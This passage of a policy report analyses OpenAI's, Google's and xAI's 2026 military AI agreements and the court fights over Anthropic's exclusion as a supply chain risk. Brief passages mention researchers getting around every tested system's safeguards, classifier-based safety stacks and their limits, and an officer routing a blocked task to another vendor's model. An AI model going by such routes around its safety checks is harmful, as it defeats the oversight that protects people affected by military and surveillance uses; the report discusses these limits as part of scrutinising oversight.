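Their simpler and more convincing point is that lawyers who want to fix the law as of a certain date use an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI has not published one. The only date in the published text is the directive's, January 25, 2023, which appears in the sentence about testing. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that this date gives OpenAI's reading some support but cannot settle the matter without the rest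 of the contract. At most, the published text freezes the testing rules. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, sees the Pentagon's own policy as the only real restriction beyond the law, and the Pentagon can change that policy whenever it wants.

OpenAI has a better argument about hardware. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud-only restriction limits the Pentagon more than the law does, and OpenAI can easily check compliance because it never hands over the model. But the argument is too broad, since a drone with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server. Cloud models can also rank targets for an officer, which OpenAI has not promised to prevent.

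### Surveillance of Americans

Under the February text, intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. The Pentagon may not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Any use for domestic law enforcement must comply with the law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police.

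All of these laws already bind the Pentagon. Tillipman says repeating them in a contract still has some value, because OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights but could treat a violation as a breach of its own agreement.

The text did not clearly cover data that the Pentagon buys. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* points out that officials may not regard purchased records as "private", and that with almost any limit in place, monitoring would no longer be "unconstrained". The text would probably have allowed the consulate search, in which an analyst uses purchased phone records to profile visitors.

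The Pentagon and Anthropic had also failed to agree on the use of purchased data. According to a New York Times account quoted by Transformer, in the last call on February 27 Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on unclassified commercial data. Michael said Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon away from any "PUBLIC database". The two accounts differ in tone, but both support what Amodei wrote in his leaked memo.

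OpenAI's first replies about data bought from brokers were confused. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, said the agreement did not permit bulk analysis of this data. Mulligan said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such analysis. She was wrong, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had already admitted buying location data, and the NSA confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing records. She later conceded to Transformer that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but insisted that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Neither she nor Barak identified the clause containing that prohibition.

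On March 2, after criticism from the public and staff, OpenAI published two more sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

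The second sentence forbids something that is probably legal now, so it is the published contract's clearest example of a limit that goes beyond the law. Its weak point is the word "deliberate". Tillipman (2026) warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the Pentagon could treat information about Americans as an incidental result of a broader task. In the consulate example, an analyst who profiles a visitor known to be American is plainly acting deliberately, but one who searches for foreign agents and gets results about several hundred Americans might not be.

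A former Pentagon official called the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on citizens as "surveillance." Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. But OpenAI has not published a definition that would resolve his doubt.

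If the Pentagon signed the amendment as published, it gave OpenAI much of the protection on purchased data that it had refused Anthropic a few days earlier. The main difference may be who interprets the limit. Tillipman writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's wording leaves the interpretation to the government.

It is slightly uncertain whether the Pentagon signed OpenAI's revised agreement. Axios' sources said on March 3 that it had not yet been formally signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). On May 1, OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced in early March, according to *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026). That suggests the amendment took effect, but no signed copy is public.

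OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the company's services without a new agreement. This would be stricter than Anthropic's terms in one respect, since Anthropic was willing to work with the NSA. But the two published sentences do not include this restriction. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said a real exclusion would be written into the contract and not just announced online.

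Mulligan told one critic that she was not "obligated to share contract language" and that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI may therefore not want to keep the exclusion for long, even if it is binding.

### Who checks, and what happens in a disagreement

OpenAI relies most on its safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that flag prohibited uses). The company says it has "full discretion" over the stack and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are supposed to help.

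Anthropic could neither see nor block the military's prompts to Claude Gov, but its contract banned some uses even when they were lawful. OpenAI gave up that kind of ban on autonomous weapons and, by its own account, got technical control in exchange. Tillipman (2026) argues that this control may limit the Pentagon more in practice than the terms Anthropic wanted.

The published text does not settle whose terms take priority when a classifier blocks a lawful request. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes". Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to use models free of policy constraints on lawful military work, which suggests that the Pentagon would not accept the block for long.

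Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed less influence for the company in private than it did in public. At a staff meeting on March 3 he said, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He explained that the Pentagon would listen to technical advice but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Tillipman quotes him as hoping that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safety stack therefore sounds more like something the Pentagon tolerates while it wants the product than a firm contractual right.

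The checks also have practical limits. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to Transformer. A few engineers with security clearances cannot monitor a department with more than 2 million service members. Under the contract The Intercept obtained, those engineers' job is to help officials use the system. The contract's oversight section is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives OpenAI the powers the company describes.

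OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But it would first have to learn of the violation, and by then the surveillance or attack would already have happened. The law that governs most disputes over federal contracts does not cover prototype agreements, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. Ending the contract might also be difficult. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

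### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents, a version of the contract labeled P00003, includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the work OpenAI must deliver. It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that it was not in the final agreement. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

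The documents suggest otherwise. On February 6, OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper indicating that OpenAI had accepted the contents of P00003. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released files is marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, told the outlet hours later to disregard that confirmation, and some days later said it was not the final version. The lawyer promised to send the correct one but gave no date.

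The denials could be true if more than one text carried the label P00003 and the signed paper refers to the other one. Bliss's statement would also be true if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on February 6 and a later version had dropped it, but Evans's denial rules that out. The February 27 agreement has a section on mission models with the same heading, but the government has blacked out all of its text. The public cannot know who is right until the Pentagon releases the version it says it signed.

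How much the phrase would have changed is also unclear. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer, thinks it probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant something milder, since Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse classified work less often while keeping the company's two restrictions. OpenAI said in February that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off".

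OpenAI says, though, that the Pentagon asked for such a model, so the Pentagon wanted to change how the models behave as well as what the contract allowed. If Evans is right, OpenAI refused and still got the deal, which would make this one of the few known demands that a supplier successfully resisted.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google signed a deal on April 27 to allow AI in classified military work. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google confirmed amending its existing contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The details come from The Information, a technology news site, and an anonymous source. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full terms are classified.

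Google reportedly lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The deal gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

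As written, Google's restriction is broader than OpenAI's because it includes target selection and does not depend on what the law or Pentagon policy requires. But it is much less binding. "Should not" is closer to a statement of intent than "shall not", and the exception for human oversight could be read to allow even mass surveillance if someone supervises it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)).

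Google defended the arrangement as a responsible way to support national security. It said it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms, and that it still supported the "consensus" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Google apparently cannot stop a lawful use of a model it has already supplied, but it still turns down some weapons work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports.

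Even less is known about xAI. A Defense official confirmed that it had signed and had accepted "all lawful use", and xAI did not respond to Axios' questions. It has not publicly claimed any protections of its own. There is no sign that it wanted any, since it was bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software at the time, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

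### The agreements of May 1

The Pentagon's first announcement on May 1 named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Hours later Michael's office added Oracle in a post on X, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). News stories from that day therefore give the total as either seven or eight. The War Department release now lists eight.

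A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies with "agreements" were already on contract while others were still finalizing details. The Pentagon did not announce prices or say when the models would be available. OpenAI's agreement was not new, and Finley and O'Brien could not tell whether Amazon's and Microsoft's changed much, because both companies had worked on classified systems for years.

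Not all eight suppliers are replacements for Claude. OpenAI, Google and xAI train their own frontier models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle announced a deal for its classified cloud. The chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a startup it backs, make open models, which Michael wants as an American alternative to China's. As with Llama, the developer of an open model cannot see how the military uses it.

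The Pentagon's release describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". A person familiar with one of the agreements told Finley and O'Brien that it called for human oversight when the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The person did not name the company.

In her July 6 letter, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during the negotiations, and for the reasons for any differences. She gave him two weeks to answer. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February 28, how xAI's February terms compared with the later ones, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Her other questions were whether the Pentagon would revise Directive 3000.09, whether it used AI to analyze purchased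 data on Americans, and whether the contracts allowed "incidental" surveillance. The answers would resolve much of the argument over OpenAI's clauses.

### How much the rivals' signatures mattered

xAI seems to have accepted a term it had no objection to, so its signature is not evidence of leverage over xAI. It did give the Pentagon leverage over the others. Officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to accept the standard that xAI had accepted, and Hegseth told Amodei the next day that he had other suppliers. Altman felt the pressure too. At the March 3 meeting he predicted that there would always be at least one competitor, probably xAI, that would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

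Officials did not see xAI's Grok as a full replacement for Claude, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). On February 23, a source described OpenAI as "not close to getting a deal". On the morning of February 27, Altman was still saying publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, which could complicate the Pentagon's search for a replacement, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). By that night, OpenAI had become the replacement. If OpenAI and Google had both held out, the Pentagon would have had to choose between Anthropic's terms and a model it considered weaker.

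OpenAI probably got the March amendment so quickly because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and could hardly risk losing another. Google negotiated two months later, after xAI and OpenAI had both signed, and its reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's on surveillance and on control of the safety settings. One would expect this if each signature reduced the bargaining power of the companies still negotiating. Alternatively, Google may have cared less about these terms, or the leak may have left out some of its protections.

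OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready, and that it signed to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but its deal made it much easier for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

Competition is also hard to separate from the threat of exclusion, since OpenAI signed on the day the Pentagon made an example of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) notes that Google could justify its deal by pointing to the other companies and by arguing that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. The two pressures reinforced each other, because the Pentagon could threaten to exclude a supplier only because it had others, and those others had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

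Competition was probably the Pentagon's strongest lever over Google, and with OpenAI it mattered about as much as the threat of exclusion. It failed with Anthropic, which refused even though it knew xAI had signed. The Pentagon also had to wait for some of the benefits. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was added to GenAI.mil.

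Having several suppliers may matter more in the long run. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that when a military uses several companies' models at once, each company finds it harder to enforce its usage policy. If OpenAI's classifiers block a lawful task, an officer may be able to give it to Gemini or Grok instead.

### Known terms by company

| Company | Terms known | Protections claimed | Evidence |
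|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with references to existing law; March amendment on surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions; cloud only; own safety stack; cleared staff | Excerpts published by OpenAI; partly redacted contract obtained by The Intercept; no signed copy of the amendment |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose"; no veto; must help adjust safety settings | The system "should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Deal confirmed by both sides (Bloomberg Government); wording from a leak |
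| xAI (part of SpaceX) | "All lawful use" | None publicly | Defense official quoted by Axios |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Similar to OpenAI's and xAI's, according to Fortune | None known | Press report; War Department release |
| Oracle | "Lawful use" | None known | Company announcement (Oracle 2026) |
| Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | None known | War Department release |

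## Exclusion as a supply chain risk, and how the courts have ruled

OpenAI and Google signed their classified agreements after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. The risk that other suppliers will be treated the same way depends on two federal statutes. Hegseth invoked both against Anthropic on March 3, 2026, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September. The exclusion from Pentagon work therefore remains in force, but a judge has struck down most of the further measures that President Trump and Hegseth added to it.

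### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. A foreign intelligence service might, for example, hide a weakness in a router that the Pentagon later buys through an American company. The law lets the defense secretary exclude the source of such a product from national security systems, which include systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons.

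Section 4713 dates from 2018, when lawmakers were concerned about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecom equipment. It gives the head of any federal agency a similar power over a much wider range of information technology.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
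| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus a statement of which purchases the decision covers |
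| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone if national security makes the matter urgent |
| Notice to Congress | Yes, with the less intrusive measures considered | Yes |
| Whom it binds | The Pentagon and its contractors, in work on national security systems | The agency and its contractors, in the purchases that the decision covers |
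| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Suppose a defense contractor uses Claude to analyze intelligence for the Pentagon, write software for a bank and answer its own customers' emails. Either statute could let the Pentagon stop the contractor from using Claude for the intelligence work, but neither lets it interfere with the other two uses.

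An agency must also consider less intrusive measures before excluding a supplier. If it dislikes a supplier's terms, it can usually stop buying, and Congress meant the power to exclude for cases where that would not be enough. The Pentagon argues that Anthropic was such a case because the department also received Claude through other companies' products.

### The boycott that neither statute supports

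Hegseth's February ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic went much further. Read literally, it barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll.

President Trump's order to all federal agencies also went beyond section 3252, which covers only the military's systems. Other agencies could have used section 4713, but the head of each agency would have had to make separate findings. The agencies that dropped Claude in the following days generally cited the president's order.

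The government's lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant the boycott literally, because he had no authority to impose it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her final ruling. Hegseth had called his decision final and had never withdrawn it, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer would not agree to a court order against enforcing it. Lin reasoned that if courts could not review orders that officials had no power to give, officials would escape review precisely when they had clearly broken the law.

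### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Lin first blocked the measures on March 26, while the case was pending. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing" them. It restored the conditions that existed before the president's announcement, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

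On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect but argued that Anthropic had only been stating a position in a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed, because Amodei was also talking to the public about how far the government should go in using AI for surveillance and war. She based her finding of motive on officials' attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and on the fact that they acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

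The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action, not just that it could have, if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found no such proof. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and nobody there had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

Lin also relied on the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract. She took this as an admission that signing would not have spared the company punishment. This is one of the weaker parts of her reasoning, because the government could reply that it began to distrust Anthropic only when the company refused. Much better evidence of punishment is that the measures were broad enough to reach agencies with no military role.

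Courts usually give the government more freedom to act on the speech of its employees and contractors than on the public's. Under a test named after *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a schoolteacher, they weigh the value of the speech against the government's need to run its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply because officials had gone beyond ending a contract, as any customer can, and had used powers that only a government has to bar Anthropic from all federal work and order thousands of other businesses to shun it. Lin added that Anthropic would win even under the *Pickering* test, since the measures were far broader than the risk that officials described.

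This reasoning does not affect most of the Pentagon's ordinary buying power. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. A contractor that loses business solely because it criticized the president might still have a case. When Lin asked about that situation, the government's lawyer declined to say whether it would violate the First Amendment.

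Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had written that the "operational veto" he saw in Anthropic's restrictions was enough to meet it. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them at length.

By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model. At a hearing on July 30, its lawyers said AI models were too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate, according to Fortune (2026). If so, the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models. The only difference was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic, and Lin thought a law limited to "adversaries" required more than distrust.

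The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but there was no sign that he had considered any, and he sent six congressional committees identical letters that did not discuss the alternatives. Under the Pentagon's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

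Lin found that this haste had also violated Anthropic's right to due process. An American company with a large federal business was entitled to see the case against it and respond before the government acted, unless there was a real emergency. By responding, Anthropic might have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could access installed models.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that five agencies, including NASA, had not been shown to have made a final decision against Claude.

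Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, agreed that courts should be able to review such decisions. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason for the Pentagon to want a different supplier, but it does not justify the boycott. Lin objected to the designation on the ground that Congress had written section 3252 for a different problem.

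### The appeals court refuses to suspend the exclusion

Lin could not rule on the exclusion under section 4713, because challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On March 11, Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the exclusion until it had decided the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied the request on April 8 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

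The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win. Instead, they compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Anthropic stood to lose money it could never recover, although the judges noted that its refusal had been good publicity. Amodei had told employees that Claude was number two in the app store. Suspending the exclusion would have forced the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war, which the judges thought was worse than a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

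They treated the constitutional harm as mostly financial too, because Anthropic had not shown that the exclusion was silencing it during the case. That is hard to dispute, given how much the company was saying in public. But Lin later also considered the effect on others, citing AI workers who warned that the measures were discouraging professional debate and trade associations whose members feared similar treatment.

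The April order kept Lin's injunction, then less than two weeks old, from bringing Claude back into Pentagon work. But the panel agreed to hear the case quickly, and it asked both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. That request suggests the judges were not yet sure how the technology worked.

At the hearing on May 19, Henderson told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Katsas and Rao were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the company might be enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

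The Pentagon reconsidered its decision while the case was pending and upheld it in early June. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it sooner, but both sides wanted the court to go ahead (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The court then combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic.

The government won, although fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic and only Thayer filed one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

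### What it means to "manipulate" a product

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 192 F.4th 537. Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems created a risk covered by section 4713 (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

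The judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that a supplier manipulates a product by shaping what it will do, whatever the supplier's motive. Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the word requires subversion or deceit.

If a developer trained a model to refuse to compile profiles of Americans and told the Pentagon before the sale, it would have manipulated the model under the majority's reading, because it decided what the model will and won't do for the military. This would not be manipulation under Henderson's reading, because the developer hid nothing. Secretly training the model to leave names out of the profiles would count as manipulation under both readings.

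The text partly supports each side. Section 4713 refers to "any person", while section 3252 refers to an "adversary", so Congress apparently did not want to limit the newer law, section 4713, to enemies. The word "maliciously" applies to adding unwanted functions, and Congress did not repeat it before "manipulate", which favors the majority.

On the other hand, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, which would favor Henderson. Ordinary usage does not settle the matter, since "manipulate" can mean operating something, such as an aircraft's controls, or exploiting someone by deception. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its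 ruling and argues that Congress's own statements show it had other threats in mind.

The majority's reading has practical appeal, because software that won't carry out a commander's order causes the same trouble whether its supplier was malicious or conscientious. But every software company shapes what its products do. If that alone counts as manipulation, nearly every supplier meets that part of the definition, and only the rest of the statute limits whom the Pentagon can exclude. The Pentagon must still find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but courts usually defer to the government on such national security judgments.

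The reading also doesn't fit Anthropic's case well. The company's two restrictions limited how officials were allowed to use Claude without changing how Claude would behave. The manipulation theory better fits a future version that Anthropic might train to behave differently, or the refusals it trains into its models generally. In April the panel had mentioned both the regular updates and the built-in safeguards.

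The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had supported Anthropic in court, objected to the ruling's breadth. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

### Why the courts disagreed about retaliation

Anthropic made the same constitutional complaint in Washington as in California. The majority rejected it, holding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

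Much of the disagreement about retaliation follows from the disagreement about the statutes. If a supplier creates a covered risk by insisting on control over how its product behaves, Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon a lawful reason to exclude it that was unrelated to its press statements. In April the same three judges had described that refusal as the "impetus" for the exclusion. Lin had held that open disagreement over contract terms was not a supply chain risk, which left officials' anger at Anthropic's public criticism as the most obvious explanation for the exclusion.

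The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin considered the measures together, including the president's order and the boycott, and their excesses influenced her view of the designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like a customer's decision.

This does not fully explain the difference. An official can have a lawful reason available and still act out of spite, which is why Lin insisted on proof that the government would have acted anyway. Hegseth also made both decisions on the same day, relying largely on Michael's memo. If Lin is right about why Hegseth used section 3252, it is hard to believe he had a wholly different motive for using section 4713.

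Still, both rulings can stand legally. They concern different statutes and different orders, and neither court has to follow the other.

| Measure | Legal basis | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | None that Lin accepted | Lin barred the agencies she ruled against from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic | None, as the government concedes | Struck down by Lin |
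| Designation under section 3252 | National security systems | Struck down by Lin |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Pentagon purchases of information technology | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

The Pentagon has therefore kept the part of the exclusion that matters most for its own work. Section 4713 covers more technology than the older section 3252, so losing section 3252 makes little difference to the department. Anthropic has regained the right to sell to civilian agencies and to do other business with defense contractors, which is probably worth far more to it than the Pentagon agreement was.

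The lawful exclusion can have some of the same effect as the unlawful boycott, because contractors may stop using Anthropic's products even where they don't have to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop the products entirely. A company that uses Claude in its offices has to keep its output out of Pentagon projects, and may find it simpler to buy something else.

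### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth wrongly skipped the notice and chance to respond that section 4713 normally guarantees. The company received the full written determination only on March 19.

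Anthropic warns that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). That is a little too broad, since the Pentagon would have nothing to exclude if a company refused to sell at all. The risk applies to companies that want to sell on their own terms, or whose products reach the Pentagon through someone else.

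By November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts reject most petitions for rehearing. But this petition is stronger than most because the panel was split, the case raises a new question about an important statute, and a ruling in California went the other way.

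A decision to rehear the case would not automatically end Claude's exclusion. In April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion, so Anthropic would probably have to win the rehearing or persuade the judges to suspend it in the meantime.

### What the Pentagon could do to other suppliers

If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's control over its product as a security risk without accusing the supplier of bad intentions. OpenAI would have reason to worry, because it claims far more control over its safety stack than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If a classifier blocked a lawful military task and OpenAI refused to change it, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI was manipulating the product in the sense the majority accepted. Google has less to fear here because it has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request.

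The same argument could apply to companies outside AI, such as a cloud provider that regularly updates its software. Other agencies could use it too, because section 4713 is not limited to the Pentagon. An agency would still need to make the required findings, and the supplier could still seek review in the D.C. Circuit. But a supplier in negotiations would know that the Pentagon had used this power once and won.

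If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would need evidence of subversion or deceit to exclude a supplier under section 4713, and a public argument about terms would not be enough. The department would keep its ordinary buying powers but could no longer order all its contractors at once to stop using an honest supplier that refuses its terms in Pentagon work.

The full court could also rule for Anthropic only on procedure, which would give other suppliers limited help. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company", but the court sent the decision back to the department without canceling it. A supplier that won this way might get notice and 30 days to answer, and then be excluded again. The Pentagon has already reconsidered Anthropic's exclusion once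 and left it in place.

The California ruling matters most to suppliers that want to disagree publicly with the Pentagon. If it survives the government's appeals, officials could not respond to criticism by cutting a company off from the whole government. A future administration might try a government-wide ban again if a higher court reversed Lin's finding of retaliation, but it would still need a legal basis for a boycott of a supplier's private business.

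## What the exclusion cost Anthropic and the Pentagon

The exclusion had been in force for more than six months when the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September 2026. In that time, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled. The Pentagon went to war with Iran while still relying on the Anthropic model it was trying to remove.

### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's most certain loss was its Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon had committed just under $2 million of the agreement's $200 million ceiling, so Anthropic mainly lost the chance to earn the rest and to win a production contract later.

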